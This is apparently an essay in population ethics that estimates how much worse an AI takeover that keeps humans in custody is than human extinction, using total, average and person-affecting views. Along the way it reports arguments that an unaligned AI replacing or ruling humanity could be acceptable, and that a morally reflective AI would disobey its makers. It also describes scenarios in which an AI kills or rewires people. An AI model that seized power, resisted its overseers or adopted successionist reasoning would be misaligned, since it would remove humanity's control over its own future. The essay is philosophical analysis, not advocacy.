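The background is large if it includes animals. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates in the past 500 million years. Most were small, and many died very young, so their average welfare was probably close to 0. Here is what happens to L on the average view when animals at welfare 0 join the 100 billion past humans:

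| Animals in the background | L, good custody (60) | L, poor custody (30) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 10^13 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 10^16 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 6.6 × 10^17 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| 5 × 10^20 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |

It takes relatively few animals to overturn the verdict that extinction is better than poor custody. About 33 billion at welfare 0 are enough to bring the average before the takeover below 30, and Tarsney and Thomas put the number of wild mammals alive today at 100 billion or more. L then depends on how much a mouse counts. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests a fiftieth of a person, which reduces the mammal background to about 10^16. Weighting by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10^13. A defender of the average view could therefore get an L of 0.25 or 0.99 depending on how dead animals count, which is a poor basis for deciding how bad custody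 is.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that ignoring the past and averaging only over lives that present choices can still affect sets people with identical values against each other. In their example, A creates either one person at welfare 0 now or one at −1 later. B then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. B averages only over later lives, so B will create the larger group only if there is a person at −1 to outweigh. A wants the larger group and so creates the person at −1, although both A and B would have preferred the larger group without that person. Extinction raises a simpler difficulty, because if nobody lives after it, there are no lives to average over.

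The background population might also extend beyond Earth. The universe appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part humans could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, most lives are permanently out of reach. Suppose there are 10^33 such unreachable lives, with average welfare 0. L for good custody on the average view is then 1 − 7.5 × 10^−15, the same as on the total view. The average view also then implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion that Tarsney and Thomas call Repugnant Addition. It ranks adding the 10^32 humans at welfare 1 above adding 10^30 free humans at welfare 80, because the first group would raise the average to 0.09 and the second only to 0.08.

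If wild animals' lives are bad on balance, as some researchers fear, the background average is negative. Mogensen notes that average and variable-value views would then resemble a critical-level view with a negative c, so that even lives slightly worse than nothing could count in favour of survival. Most population ethicists find that absurd, but other people may not. Mogensen and colleagues found that non-philosophers comparing concrete populations tended to judge it good to add people in misery if this raised the average, though they leaned mildly against the idea when asked about it in the abstract.

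Tarsney and Thomas consider a 50% risk of losing 10^17 future people whose lives would be twice as good as present ones. On the average view with no background population, the present generation should give up about two billionths of its welfare to cut the risk by one in a billion. With 10^20 background lives at welfare 0, it should give up about 2% for the same reduction, almost exactly the same as on the corresponding critical-level view.

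### The impossibility theorems

Parfit hoped that someone would find a "Theory X" without such drawbacks. A short argument shows why this is difficult. It starts with ten billion people at welfare 80. Adding another ten billion at welfare 30, without affecting anyone else, surely doesn't make things worse. Moving all 20 billion to welfare 60 then surely makes things better, since it raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality. If any two populations can be ranked, 20 billion people at 60 are better than ten billion at 80. Repeating the two steps leads to the conclusion that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than the original ten billion.

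Average and critical-level views can block the argument by implying that the addition is worse, and critical-range views by implying that it is incomparable. Greaves surveys impossibility theorems, each showing that no axiology can meet all of a set of conditions that most people find compelling. These conditions include avoiding the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions and preferring an equal population to an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare. Every way out of the argument therefore violates some condition of this kind. Dropping axiology doesn't help, because Arrhenius has proved parallel results about what people ought to choose.

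One bad implication is therefore not enough to refute a view, whether it is the total view or one that makes custody look mild. Some philosophers respond by questioning the assumption that any two populations can be ranked, or by letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on what other options are available. Others accept the Repugnant Conclusion, partly because people are bad at imagining very large numbers. Greaves notes that accepting it avoids every existing theorem, since each assumes that the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it is false. But accepting it also removes the main reason for rejecting the total view, on which L is almost 1 whenever free humans would have settled space.

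## Counting the AI's own minds

The rankings so far have assumed that the universe outside human settlements contains nothing that matters. But an AI that takes over will presumably do something with it, and if the AI is sentient or creates sentient beings, their welfare counts as much as anyone else's on an impersonal view. Greaves argues that humans stand out among Earth's species for their sentience and intelligence, so replacement by another kind of being with both properties need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She adds that even a non-sentient AI could replace humanity without causing a catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare.

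### A formula that includes AI minds

Let *a* be the value of the AI's civilisation and *h* the value of the surviving humans' lives, both as shares of the value of H. A universe with no further life counts as 0. The human-directed future is then worth 1, custody *a* + *h*, and extinction *a*, so

L = (1 − a − h) / (1 − a) = 1 − h / (1 − a)

Extinction loses 1 − *a* and custody loses 1 − *a* − *h*. A higher *a* shrinks both losses by the same amount, so the gap between them is still *h*.

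Greenblatt guessed in a forum discussion that AIs that take over would realise 10 to 30% of the value humans would. For *h*, suppose the AI leaves humans a billionth of the reachable universe and that value is proportional to resources.

| a | Loss from extinction, as a share of H | L |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 − 5 × 10^−10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 10^−9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 − 1.1 × 10^−9 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 − 1.4 × 10^−9 |
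| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 − 10^−7 |
| 1 − 2 × 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−9 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | A gain of 0.5 | 1 + 2 × 10^−9 |

Greenblatt's range reduces the loss from a takeover by 10 to 30%, but it changes L only in the tenth decimal place. L falls to a half only when *a* is within two billionths of 1, and at that point the loss from a takeover is almost zero. If *a* is above 1, L is slightly above 1 but no longer measures a loss, because on this view custody and extinction are both better than the human-directed future.

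Even the exception near 1 may be an artefact of the formula, which assumes that the AI's civilisation is equally good whether or not it spares humans. But the AI's own minds can't use the resources it leaves to the survivors. If humans keep a share *r* of the resources, custody is worth *a*(1 − *r*) + *h*. When *h* equals *r*, as in the table, L is exactly 1 − *r* for every *a* except 1, where it is undefined. The closer the AI's minds come to using resources as well as free humans would, the more value is lost by leaving some to the survivors.

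AI minds make a much bigger difference to the average view. In the previous section's example, good custody, with 10^16 lives at welfare 60, had an L of 0.5. Adding 10^30 AI minds at welfare 20 to both custody and extinction brings the average to about 20 in each, against 80 for the human-directed future, and L is then within 10^−14 of 1. The variable-value view that gave 0.26 now gives practically 1 as well. So the mildest impersonal verdicts on custody depend on the AI's minds being non-sentient, or few compared with the humans it keeps.

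### The charge of favouring the human species

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that *a* could plausibly be around 1 or higher. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he contrasts an AI takeover with an asteroid strike. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a universe without complex life, so Bostrom's astronomical waste argument applies directly. An AI that replaced humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation among the stars. A total utilitarian therefore has to compare a human civilisation with an artificial one, and can't assume that the artificial one is worth nothing.

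The usual longtermist case for delaying AI extends the astronomical waste argument to AI takeovers. Barnett replies that this treats replacement by another form of life as if it were the end of all value. Anyone who wants to keep the conclusion needs evidence that AI civilisations would be much worse, and he finds the evidence weak. He suspects that many people are really attached to the human species as such, over and above the people in it. On a view like that, he says, it would be acceptable to delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, at the cost of billions of lives, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely. He calls this speciesist. (He also thinks that existing people would gain from faster AI, which is a separate argument.)

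Barnett considers two reasons why aligned AIs might produce more welfare than unaligned ones. The first is that aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious. But he points out that developers would train both kinds on much the same human data. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago.

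The other reason is that aligned AIs might be keener to fill the universe with happy beings, because some humans want that. Barnett answers that few humans do. When people breed conscious creatures in large numbers, it is mostly for food, and many people would rather keep a wild habitat natural than cover it with data centres full of contented AIs. An AI without those preferences might serve utilitarian ends better than humanity would.

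This is a fair challenge to anyone who simply sets *a* to zero. But favouring the species doesn't explain well why people treat custody as nearly as bad as extinction. The species survives in custody, so someone who valued its survival for its own sake should see a huge difference between the two. Greenblatt told Barnett that extinction is not much worse than a full takeover with survivors. He also said he would be fairly happy to hand the universe to aliens (50 to 90% of the value of human control) or even to dogs with human-level intelligence. He objects to what he expects power-seizing AIs to do with the universe.

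Barnett found it odd to trust aliens more than machines that learn from human writing. But Greenblatt's 10 to 30% applies only to AIs that take over. He expects to think better of AIs that could have seized power and didn't.

### Replies to Barnett

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered Barnett with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humanity gives each of those thousand equal weight, so utilitarianism gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds S sets drawn at random from the million. It has an S/1,000,000 chance of including utilitarianism, which then gets a weight of 1/S, so the expected weight is 1/1,000,000. If value is proportional to that weight, *a* is 0.001.

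This argument depends mostly on the random draw. Barnett expects AIs to pick up human moral concepts in training, and he thinks wanting many good experiences to exist is an idea simple enough for other conscious beings to arrive at. He added that human values change too. Utilitarianism barely existed as a cultural force 500 years ago, and nobody knows what people will believe in another 500. Shah replied that he shares far more background with future humans than with AIs. People become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and an AI might lack any of these.

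They disagreed less about alignment than this suggests. Shah accepted that alignment work might be neutral or even harmful on the total view, but he objected to the post using that uncertainty to make readers sceptical of slowing AI down.

Greenblatt replied that beings designed to have wonderful lives could hold far more value per unit of computing power than AIs doing economic work. The small share of resources that people spend on creating good lives could therefore outweigh everything else, and the welfare of AI workers would be negligible. Barnett saw no reason why a selfish AI's happiness should count for less than happiness that someone else creates out of altruism. It doesn't count for less, but selfish owners who don't want more beings to exist will create far fewer of them. If Greenblatt is right about this, *a* depends mainly on what the AI chooses to create and hardly at all on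 its own feelings.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar distinction in an earlier essay on unaligned AI. He argued that an AI can deserve moral concern without wanting anything good, and that what it wants matters more for the long-run future. He worried that compassionate people would slide from caring about an AI's welfare to being happy with whatever it chose to do, especially once companies could build AIs that were good at seeming sympathetic. Christiano also objected to thinking of AIs as humanity's children, in a passage that Barnett quotes. He thought it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

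Christiano still thought that some unaligned AIs could be worth having. Forced to guess, he said that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value that people lose by building it, though he might revise the figure to zero or to above 90% after more thought. An *a* of 0.25 is within Greenblatt's range. Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if handing it the world would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. With extinction at 0 and aligned AI at 1, that requires an *a* of at least 0.9. He thought some unaligned AIs would meet this standard, such as a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation under conditions much like Earth's.

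He still preferred alignment, mainly because people who control their AIs can hand over the universe later, after more thought, but can't take it back once they have lost control. A commenter made the same point to Barnett, who replied that keeping this option open looks neutral only to someone who already trusts human values. On the total view, the option is worthless if the people holding it would never use it well. But to justify giving it up, one would have to be quite confident that humans would choose badly.

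### Sentience and motives

Many of the estimates of *a* start from a guess about sentience. Shah is less confident than Barnett that AIs will feel anything, and one reason he gives is how they learn. In humans, learning and thinking happen in one brain, and pleasure and pain seem to help with learning. In the usual method for training neural networks, a separate procedure adjusts the network from outside, and the network never receives the reward as an input. Shah guessed there was about a 20% chance that, for a reason like this, evolution needed feelings and AI design doesn't. He called that number very made-up.

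*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, reports that ethicists reject "carbon chauvinism", the idea that only biological minds can matter, and that researchers increasingly favour precaution about AI sentience. Precaution is a good reason not to mistreat an AI that might be sentient, but it doesn't justify counting an AI civilisation's possible welfare as certain. If an AI civilisation would be worth 0.6 if sentient and nothing otherwise, a 50% chance of sentience makes its expected value 0.3.

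The AI's motives could still raise *a* if intelligence leads to better values. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AIs will converge on them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then disobey orders that conflicted with the moral truths it had found. The argument works only if the AI is moved by moral truths as well as able to discover them, and a takeover is poor evidence that it is moved by them.

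In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants to give AIs most high-stakes decisions and prefers AIs whose values change as they reflect. But the proposal applies only after people have made the AIs aligned and coherent and have tested them well. An AI that seizes power against its makers' intentions fails at least the alignment condition, so we can't assume it would be as valuable as a carefully chosen successor.

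### Super-beneficiaries and the case for AI successors

A value of *a* above 1 is easier to imagine if the best lives need not look like human ones. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Some would produce more experience from the same resources, since software is quick to copy and digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people. Others would make the experience itself better. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end all further chance of having children, while no single meal offers a comparable gain. A designer of digital minds could leave out that imbalance.

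The human-directed future may also be easy to surpass. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill expects that the future, if humanity survives, will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If H reaches 5% of the best and an AI civilisation reaches 10%, *a* is 2. But humans could create super-beneficiaries themselves, and an AI could fill galaxies with unconscious factories, so none of this shows that *a* is likely to be above 1.

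Super-beneficiaries can also make custody worse than extinction on the total view. In an illustration from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Suppose free humans would have filled the universe with such minds, but the survivors of a takeover stay biological on their billionth of the resources. Then *h* is only about 8 × 10^−12. If *a* is 0.3, the AI's civilisation gives up 3 × 10^−10 to make room for them, which is more than *h*, so sparing humanity lowers the total. This holds whenever *a* is above 1/120, provided the AI would have used the extra resources as well as it uses the rest. Shulman and Bostrom note that if super-beneficiaries already existed, simple utilitarianism would favour transferring everything to them and letting humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

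They recommend a compromise. If super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, the outcome is about 99.99% as good as possible on the total view. It is perhaps over 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective, because the human share would still be astronomically large. The main difficulty is making such an arrangement last, since in custody it would last only as long as the AI allowed it.

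Some people go further and welcome AI successors. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor". *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition of successionists as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes how many readers took him to be endorsing replacement.

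In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. On the total view, that gamble could look worthwhile to someone confident that *a* is well above 1. But the arguments for such a high *a* are mostly about what AIs could be like, while the decision depends on the AIs people actually build.

Not all opponents of succession dispute the value of *a*. The forum post *Why I am not a successionist* expresses a preference for a future in which humanity's actual descendants spread to other planets, even if they do so more slowly and produce less total welfare. That preference is incompatible with the total view. Torres points out that many people who reject AI successors still want posthumans to replace today's species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of human beings. An impersonal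 view gives no reason to prefer these posthumans to AIs whose lives are equally good. Shulman and Bostrom state the principle that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the idea appeals to people because it relieves painful thoughts about AI risk. That may be true of many believers, but it has no bearing on whether AI minds could have good lives.

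Other people who expect AI rule are merely resigned to it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) describes someone at a large AI lab who said that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was still much better than everyone dying. On the total view, with the figures above, the difference between those two outcomes is only a billionth of what is at stake, or extinction even comes out better. His "much better" makes more sense as concern for the people who would die.

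### If the AI's civilisation is bad

An AI civilisation could also contain more suffering than happiness, which would make *a* negative. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this might happen if economic pressure led to digital minds being constantly deleted and replaced by newer versions, producing huge numbers of short lives. A commenter on Barnett's post expected AIs to spend far more of their time producing things than enjoying them. A clever mind might not need pain, since it could foresee and avoid damage, but fear and stress might still be useful to it. An AI that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to remove fear and stress from its workers.

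When *a* is −1, a takeover loses twice as much as an asteroid that ends all life from Earth. On the total view, the asteroid is then better than both custody and extinction by AI, and L moves even closer to 1. Even a small chance of such an outcome can matter. Suppose *a* has a 20% chance of being 1, a 70% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being −1. Its expected value is 0.1, at the bottom of Greenblatt's range. If the bad case is −5 instead, the expected value is −0.3. Shulman and Bostrom think it is possible to engineer misery beyond anything humans experience, and they would accept some loss to humans to make it less likely.

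Human control would not necessarily prevent this either. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. A human-directed future that depended on mistreated AIs would be worth less, perhaps less than nothing, so *a* would be a share of a very poor benchmark.

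Whether an AI spares humans may also be evidence about how it treats other minds. An AI that keeps people alive because it cares a little about others might run a kinder civilisation than one that kills them. If *a* were 0.3 for the first AI and 0.1 for the second, L would be 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Nearly all of this drop comes from the AI's own minds, so persuading the second AI to spare people would still add only *h*. The correlation could also run the other way. An AI whose designers taught it to care only about humans might keep people safe on Earth while using vast numbers of suffering workers elsewhere. If *a* were 0.1 for that AI and 0.3 for one that killed everyone, L would be about 1.29, and custody would be the worse outcome.

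## Views that count only existing or certain people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." For someone who agrees, the comparison between custody and extinction depends only on what happens to the eight billion people now alive. They needn't estimate how many people would have lived among the stars if humans had stayed free, or how happy an AI's own minds would be.

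Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and thinks it is deeply embedded in practical decisions. When a government makes a road safer, the people it saves go on to have children and grandchildren, whose combined well-being is usually far greater than that of the people saved. Economists leave these descendants out when they value road safety, and the one exception Broome knew of was a theoretical paper.

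Person-affecting views usually rest on two premises. The first is that nothing is better unless it is better for someone, and the second is that existing is not better for a person than never existing. The usual argument for the second is that if existing were better for Anna, never existing would have been worse for her, but then there would have been no Anna for it to be worse for. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, thinks this is a mistake. The comparison can hold only if Anna exists, so existing can be better for her in a world that contains her even though never existing would not be worse for her in a world that doesn't. He still defends neutrality, because he thinks a life can be good for the person who lives it without making the world better.

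### Eight billion people with 40 years each

Presentism counts only people alive at the time of choice. If each of the eight billion people alive has 40 good years left under human control, extinction would eliminate all 320 billion of those life-years. This assumes ordinary lifespans, and everyone has more to lose if free humans would have learned to live for centuries. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that takeovers short of extinction would kill about 35% of people on average. That would mean 2.8 billion deaths and 112 billion lost life-years, so L is 112/320, or 0.35.

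More generally, if a share *d* of people die and the survivors lose a share *q* of the welfare in their remaining years, then

L = d + (1 − d)q

| Custody | Loss in good life-years | L |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies, life is as good as before | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody dies, each year is a tenth worse | 32 billion | 0.1 |
| 35% die, survivors live as well as before | 112 billion | 0.35 |
| 35% die, survivors' years are a tenth worse | 133 billion | 0.42 |
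| 90% die, survivors live as well as before | 288 billion | 0.9 |

The figure of 0.35 is therefore an average over forms of custody that range from harmless to almost as bad as extinction. It also depends on what Greenblatt means by death. He counts people who are biologically alive but whose brains the AI has rewired, without their consent, to make them approve of it. He doesn't count people who willingly became digital. He notes that some survivors could have fates as bad as death or worse, which would make *q* 1 or more for them. The calculation treats every lost year alike, although many people think a death at 20 is worse than the number of years lost suggests.

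If L is 0.35, replacing extinction with custody is worth 65% as much as replacing it with a human-directed future. On the total view, that fraction was about one part in ten thousand trillion. Greenblatt expects about half of people to die in a takeover, so if survivors live as well as before, the expected loss from a takeover is about half the loss from certain extinction.

### People certain to exist and people who actually exist

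Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option is chosen. Nobody is born after extinction, so the only future people who could exist in all three outcomes are children born before the takeover, and only if the choice didn't affect who they were. Apart from them, the view counts the same people as presentism, and L is again 0.35.

Greaves objects that on necessitarianism the ranking of two outcomes can depend on which other options are available. Suppose a clinic has a frozen embryo that will become the same girl, Maya, whether humans or an AI control the future. Her life will be wonderful under human control and barely worth living under AI custody. If those are the only two options, Maya is certain to exist, and her loss counts against custody. If extinction is added as a third option, she is no longer certain to exist, so her loss doesn't count. It is hard to see why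 the possibility of everyone dying should make her poor life under custody matter less. Greaves reports that some philosophers see this dependence as a virtue, because the impossibility theorems may be a problem only for theories without it.

Actualism counts everyone who ever actually lives, including future people, and ignores people who could have lived but never do. Suppose that it adds up their welfare, that free humans would have had 10^34 future years of life and humans in custody 10^18, and that no future person would live in more than one of the outcomes. The result then depends on what happens:

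| What actually happens | Whom actualism counts | L |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | Existing people and free descendants | 1 − 2 × 10^−23 |
| Custody | Existing people and descendants in custody | About −3 million |
| Extinction | Existing people | 0.35 |

If humans keep control, custody would have been practically as bad as extinction. If the AI takes over and spares people, custody is enormously better than freedom, because only the descendants in custody are real. Greaves finds this unacceptable, since whether one outcome is better than another shouldn't depend on which of them happens. The view also gives no guidance to anyone choosing between the outcomes beforehand.

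An actualist can avoid this result by holding that existing is no better for these descendants than never existing. Their good lives then give no reason to prefer the outcome that contains them, and L goes back to 0.35 in every row.

### Future torture and the procreation asymmetry

Suppose an AI lets everyone alive enjoy their remaining 40 years and then breeds 10^16 people who spend their whole lives in agony. Presentism and necessitarianism both give this custody an L of 0, the same as if humans had kept control. Greenblatt finds pure person-affecting views very implausible because they give no weight to the torture of any number of future people.

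The usual fix is the procreation asymmetry. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, describes it as the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create people whose lives would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create people just because their lives would be good. With this asymmetry, tortured descendants count heavily against custody, but happy ones still don't count in its favor.

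Almost any large population includes some miserable people. Sparing 65% of existing people saves 208 billion life-years. If custody has 10^16 descendants who live for 100 years each, and a miserable year is as bad as an ordinary year is good, then about two billion miserable lives, or one descendant in five million, cancel the whole benefit. At any higher rate, extinction seems better than custody. The human-directed future does even worse at the same rate, because it contains far more people. This calculation supports Greenblatt's suspicion that asymmetric views end up being mainly about reducing suffering in the long run.

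McMahan uses a similar case against the asymmetry, in which people can settle a distant planet where a great many will have good lives and a much smaller number will have bad ones. If only the bad lives count, settling the planet must be wrong, which few people believe. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, replies that from each possible settler's position, a good life is much more likely than a bad one. Parents may take that kind of gamble for a child who will exist anyway, so she thinks people may take it for the settlers too.

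This may show that people would do nothing wrong by carrying on the species. But Roberts still ranks the world with the miserable settlers below the empty one, and L compares outcomes, whether or not anyone acted wrongly in bringing them about. Mogensen's reply does apply to outcomes. The argument for extinction depends on the assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad, and anyone who thinks adding good lives is neutral already has a reason to reject that assumption. The reason comes from an objection Broome meant as a refutation of neutrality.

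### Broome's objection to neutrality

If adding a child is neutral, the outcomes with and without her must be incomparable, not equally good. If adding her with welfare 5 and adding her with welfare 6 were each exactly as good as not adding her, the two additions would be equally good. But welfare 6 is better for her and worse for nobody.

Rabinowicz explains what follows with three people. Adam has welfare 3 and Eve has 4. Adding Cain with welfare 1 is neutral.

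| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | Never exists |
| Cain added | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The equal outcome is better than the one where Cain has 1, because Cain gains two units and Eve loses only one. If the original were better than the equal outcome, it would also be better than the outcome where Cain has 1, which neutrality rules out. So the original can't be better than the equal outcome. Yet the equal outcome differs from the original only in that Eve is worse off, which is bad, and Cain exists, which is neutral. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because adding Cain cancels out the harm to Eve.

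Mogensen shows that greedy neutrality can also cancel benefits, which could include surviving a takeover. In a hypothetical outcome called replacement, the AI kills everyone alive but then raises, from stored embryos, the same 10^16 descendants who would have lived in custody. Each of them gets 40 more good years than custody would have given them. The same people exist at some time in both custody and replacement, and vastly more of them gain 40 years from replacement than lose 40 years, so replacement is plausibly better than custody. But replacement only adds good lives to extinction, so by neutrality it is not better than extinction. Custody is therefore not better than extinction either, even though it saves billions of existing people.

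Presentism and necessitarianism avoid this result because they ignore the descendants, and they rank custody above both replacement and extinction. The result is a problem for people who want to be neutral about creating someone but to care about that person's welfare once they exist, which is probably the view of most people who like Narveson's slogan.

Many of Broome's critics, including Rabinowicz, reject the principle that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad. They have a point, because the principle often fails when options are incomparable. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law won't find law better because it pays an extra $1,000 a year. But we expect options to remain incomparable after a small change like that, and here they remain incomparable even though the survival of more than five billion people is at stake.

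Broome also asks why the outcomes should be incomparable. Standard examples of incomparability involve a clash between values, such as love of country and love of family, but adding a person involves no such clash. Steele, in *Neutrality and longtermism*, finds a compelling answer in the work of Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel, who treat reasons to benefit people as conditional on those people existing. Similarly, people have a reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make promises just to keep them.

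Greediness does protect the asymmetry from the charge that it favours extinction. In Mogensen's example, one person has welfare 5, and adding two more people at 1 is neutral. Changing the newcomers' welfare to −1 and 5 is an improvement, since one loses two units and the other gains four. So adding a miserable person together with a happy one need not make things worse. By the same reasoning, a few miserable descendants don't make extinction better than custody, but the happy descendants may stop custody from being better than extinction. If custody and extinction are incomparable, L is undefined.

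### Whether these views can explain why extinction seems bad

Many people think human extinction would be terrible for reasons beyond the deaths of people now alive. In another 2024 paper, to which Roberts responds, McMahan discusses a case similar to Parfit's thousand-year case, Jonathan Glover's pill that makes everyone's life as good as possible but leaves them all infertile. Like Parfit, McMahan thinks the result would be worse, and he concludes that the explanation must involve the people who would never exist. An AI could produce the same result by taking custody of humanity without killing anyone, giving people excellent lives and allowing no births. Presentism would give that outcome an L of 0 or less.

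Thornley reports a starker case from a journal referee. In it, everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no future generations unless one person scratches their finger, which hurts a little. On "hard" person-affecting views, the scratch is wrong because it harms an existing person for the sake of people who would not otherwise exist. On "soft" views, it is permissible but not required. Few people would think the scratch optional, let alone wrong.

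Roberts doesn't share the intuition that extinction is the worst outcome, but she accepts much of McMahan's explanation of it. She agrees that people who never exist matter for their own sakes and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. But she thinks he still has to show that a loss counts against an outcome in which the person who suffers it never exists, and her own view is that it doesn't. On this view, the deaths of people killed in a takeover count because those people exist in that outcome, while the losses of those who would have settled the stars don't, because they never exist in it. She says that having 20 other happy children couldn't make up for letting one child's life go from very good to worthless.

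If only existing people's losses count, her view also gives an L of 0.35. But unlike presentism, it counts the suffering of people an AI breeds and tortures, since they exist in the outcome where they suffer.

McMahan prefers a weaker asymmetry, on which there is some reason to create happy people, but less than the reason not to create equally unhappy ones. He agrees with the philosopher Christopher Belshaw that each half of the usual asymmetry casts doubt on the other. If a reason to end an agonising life as soon as it begins implies a reason not to start it, then a reason to save a newborn with a good life ahead should imply a reason to start such lives. Roberts's distinction may answer this argument, since the miserable child exists when it suffers its loss, whereas the happy child who is never born does not.

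L depends heavily on whether the reason to create happy people is weak or absent. If each future year of life counts for a fixed fraction of a year for someone now alive, and the other assumptions stay the same, L is above a half unless that fraction is below about 10^−23. A fraction of one in a million gives practically the same L as the total view.

Roberts quotes a dilemma that McMahan leaves open. If the reason to create happy people is weak, avoiding extinction matters less than many believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. It is easier to accept that the reason is weak if reasons add up across people, because even a very weak reason multiplied by 10^32 lives is an overwhelming reason to avoid extinction. But it would be an equally overwhelming reason to prevent custody, so anyone who accepts this reasoning also has to accept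 that custody is nearly as bad as extinction.

Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) considers a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on the number of happy lives. On this account, humanity is valuable for its own sake (it has "final value"), and the right response to that value is to keep humanity going. Humanity continues under custody, so the account makes extinction worse without making custody much worse, unless part of humanity's value lies in governing itself. Adding this account to presentism would lower L.

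James Fanciullo argues that views of this kind will inevitably face conflicts involving the extra value they place on humanity's survival. AI custody may be an example, because an AI could preserve the species for a billion years by keeping a small number of miserable people alive. Mogensen raises another difficulty for anyone who combines final value with neutrality. If adding good lives can cancel out other goods, it might also cancel out the value of humanity's survival.

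### Copies of existing people

Total utilitarianism could require everyone alive to give up almost everything good in their lives for an eight-in-ten-million chance of securing 10^17 happy future lives. Person-affecting views are appealing partly because they don't require this. Thornley argues that they lose this advantage once people can divide.

Suppose surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness continues into each. If she doesn't split, her life has welfare 80. If she does, her welfare is 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty each have 100 after it. To apply a person-affecting view, we have to decide whether Lefty and Righty count as extra people.

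If Lefty and Righty are both extra people, the view favours not splitting, because Anna gets 80 if she doesn't split and only 70 if she does. But if only Lefty had survived, Anna would surely have been better off splitting. Parfit asked of such a case, "How could a double success be a failure?" It is hard to see how Righty's survival as well could make things worse for Anna.

Counting each of them as half a person doesn't work either. Thornley compares three options:

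| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty | Total with half weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

Not splitting is best with half weights. But the unequal split seems better for Anna than not splitting, since she would have 100 with Lefty alone and Righty's life is also good. The equal split seems better still, because Righty gains far more than Lefty loses. So a view that favours not splitting favours an outcome that is worse for Anna, the only person certain to exist.

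The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty fully. But if people could divide enough times, this view would imply that a vast number of branches with lives barely worth living would be better than the original people's wonderful lives, much as in the Repugnant Conclusion. And if humans reproduced by splitting, as amoebae do, the view would require the same enormous sacrifices for the far future as total utilitarianism.

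This matters for custody because free humans might one day be able to copy themselves as software. Greenblatt pointed out that a person-affecting view giving equal weight to each additional good life would probably favour using much of the future's resources for happy copies of people who exist now. If such copies could fill the 10^34 years of life available to free humans, and people in custody couldn't copy themselves, presentism would give an L of 1 − 2 × 10^−23. Presentism would then imply, like the total view, that custody is nearly as bad as extinction, though it counts only people alive today and their copies.

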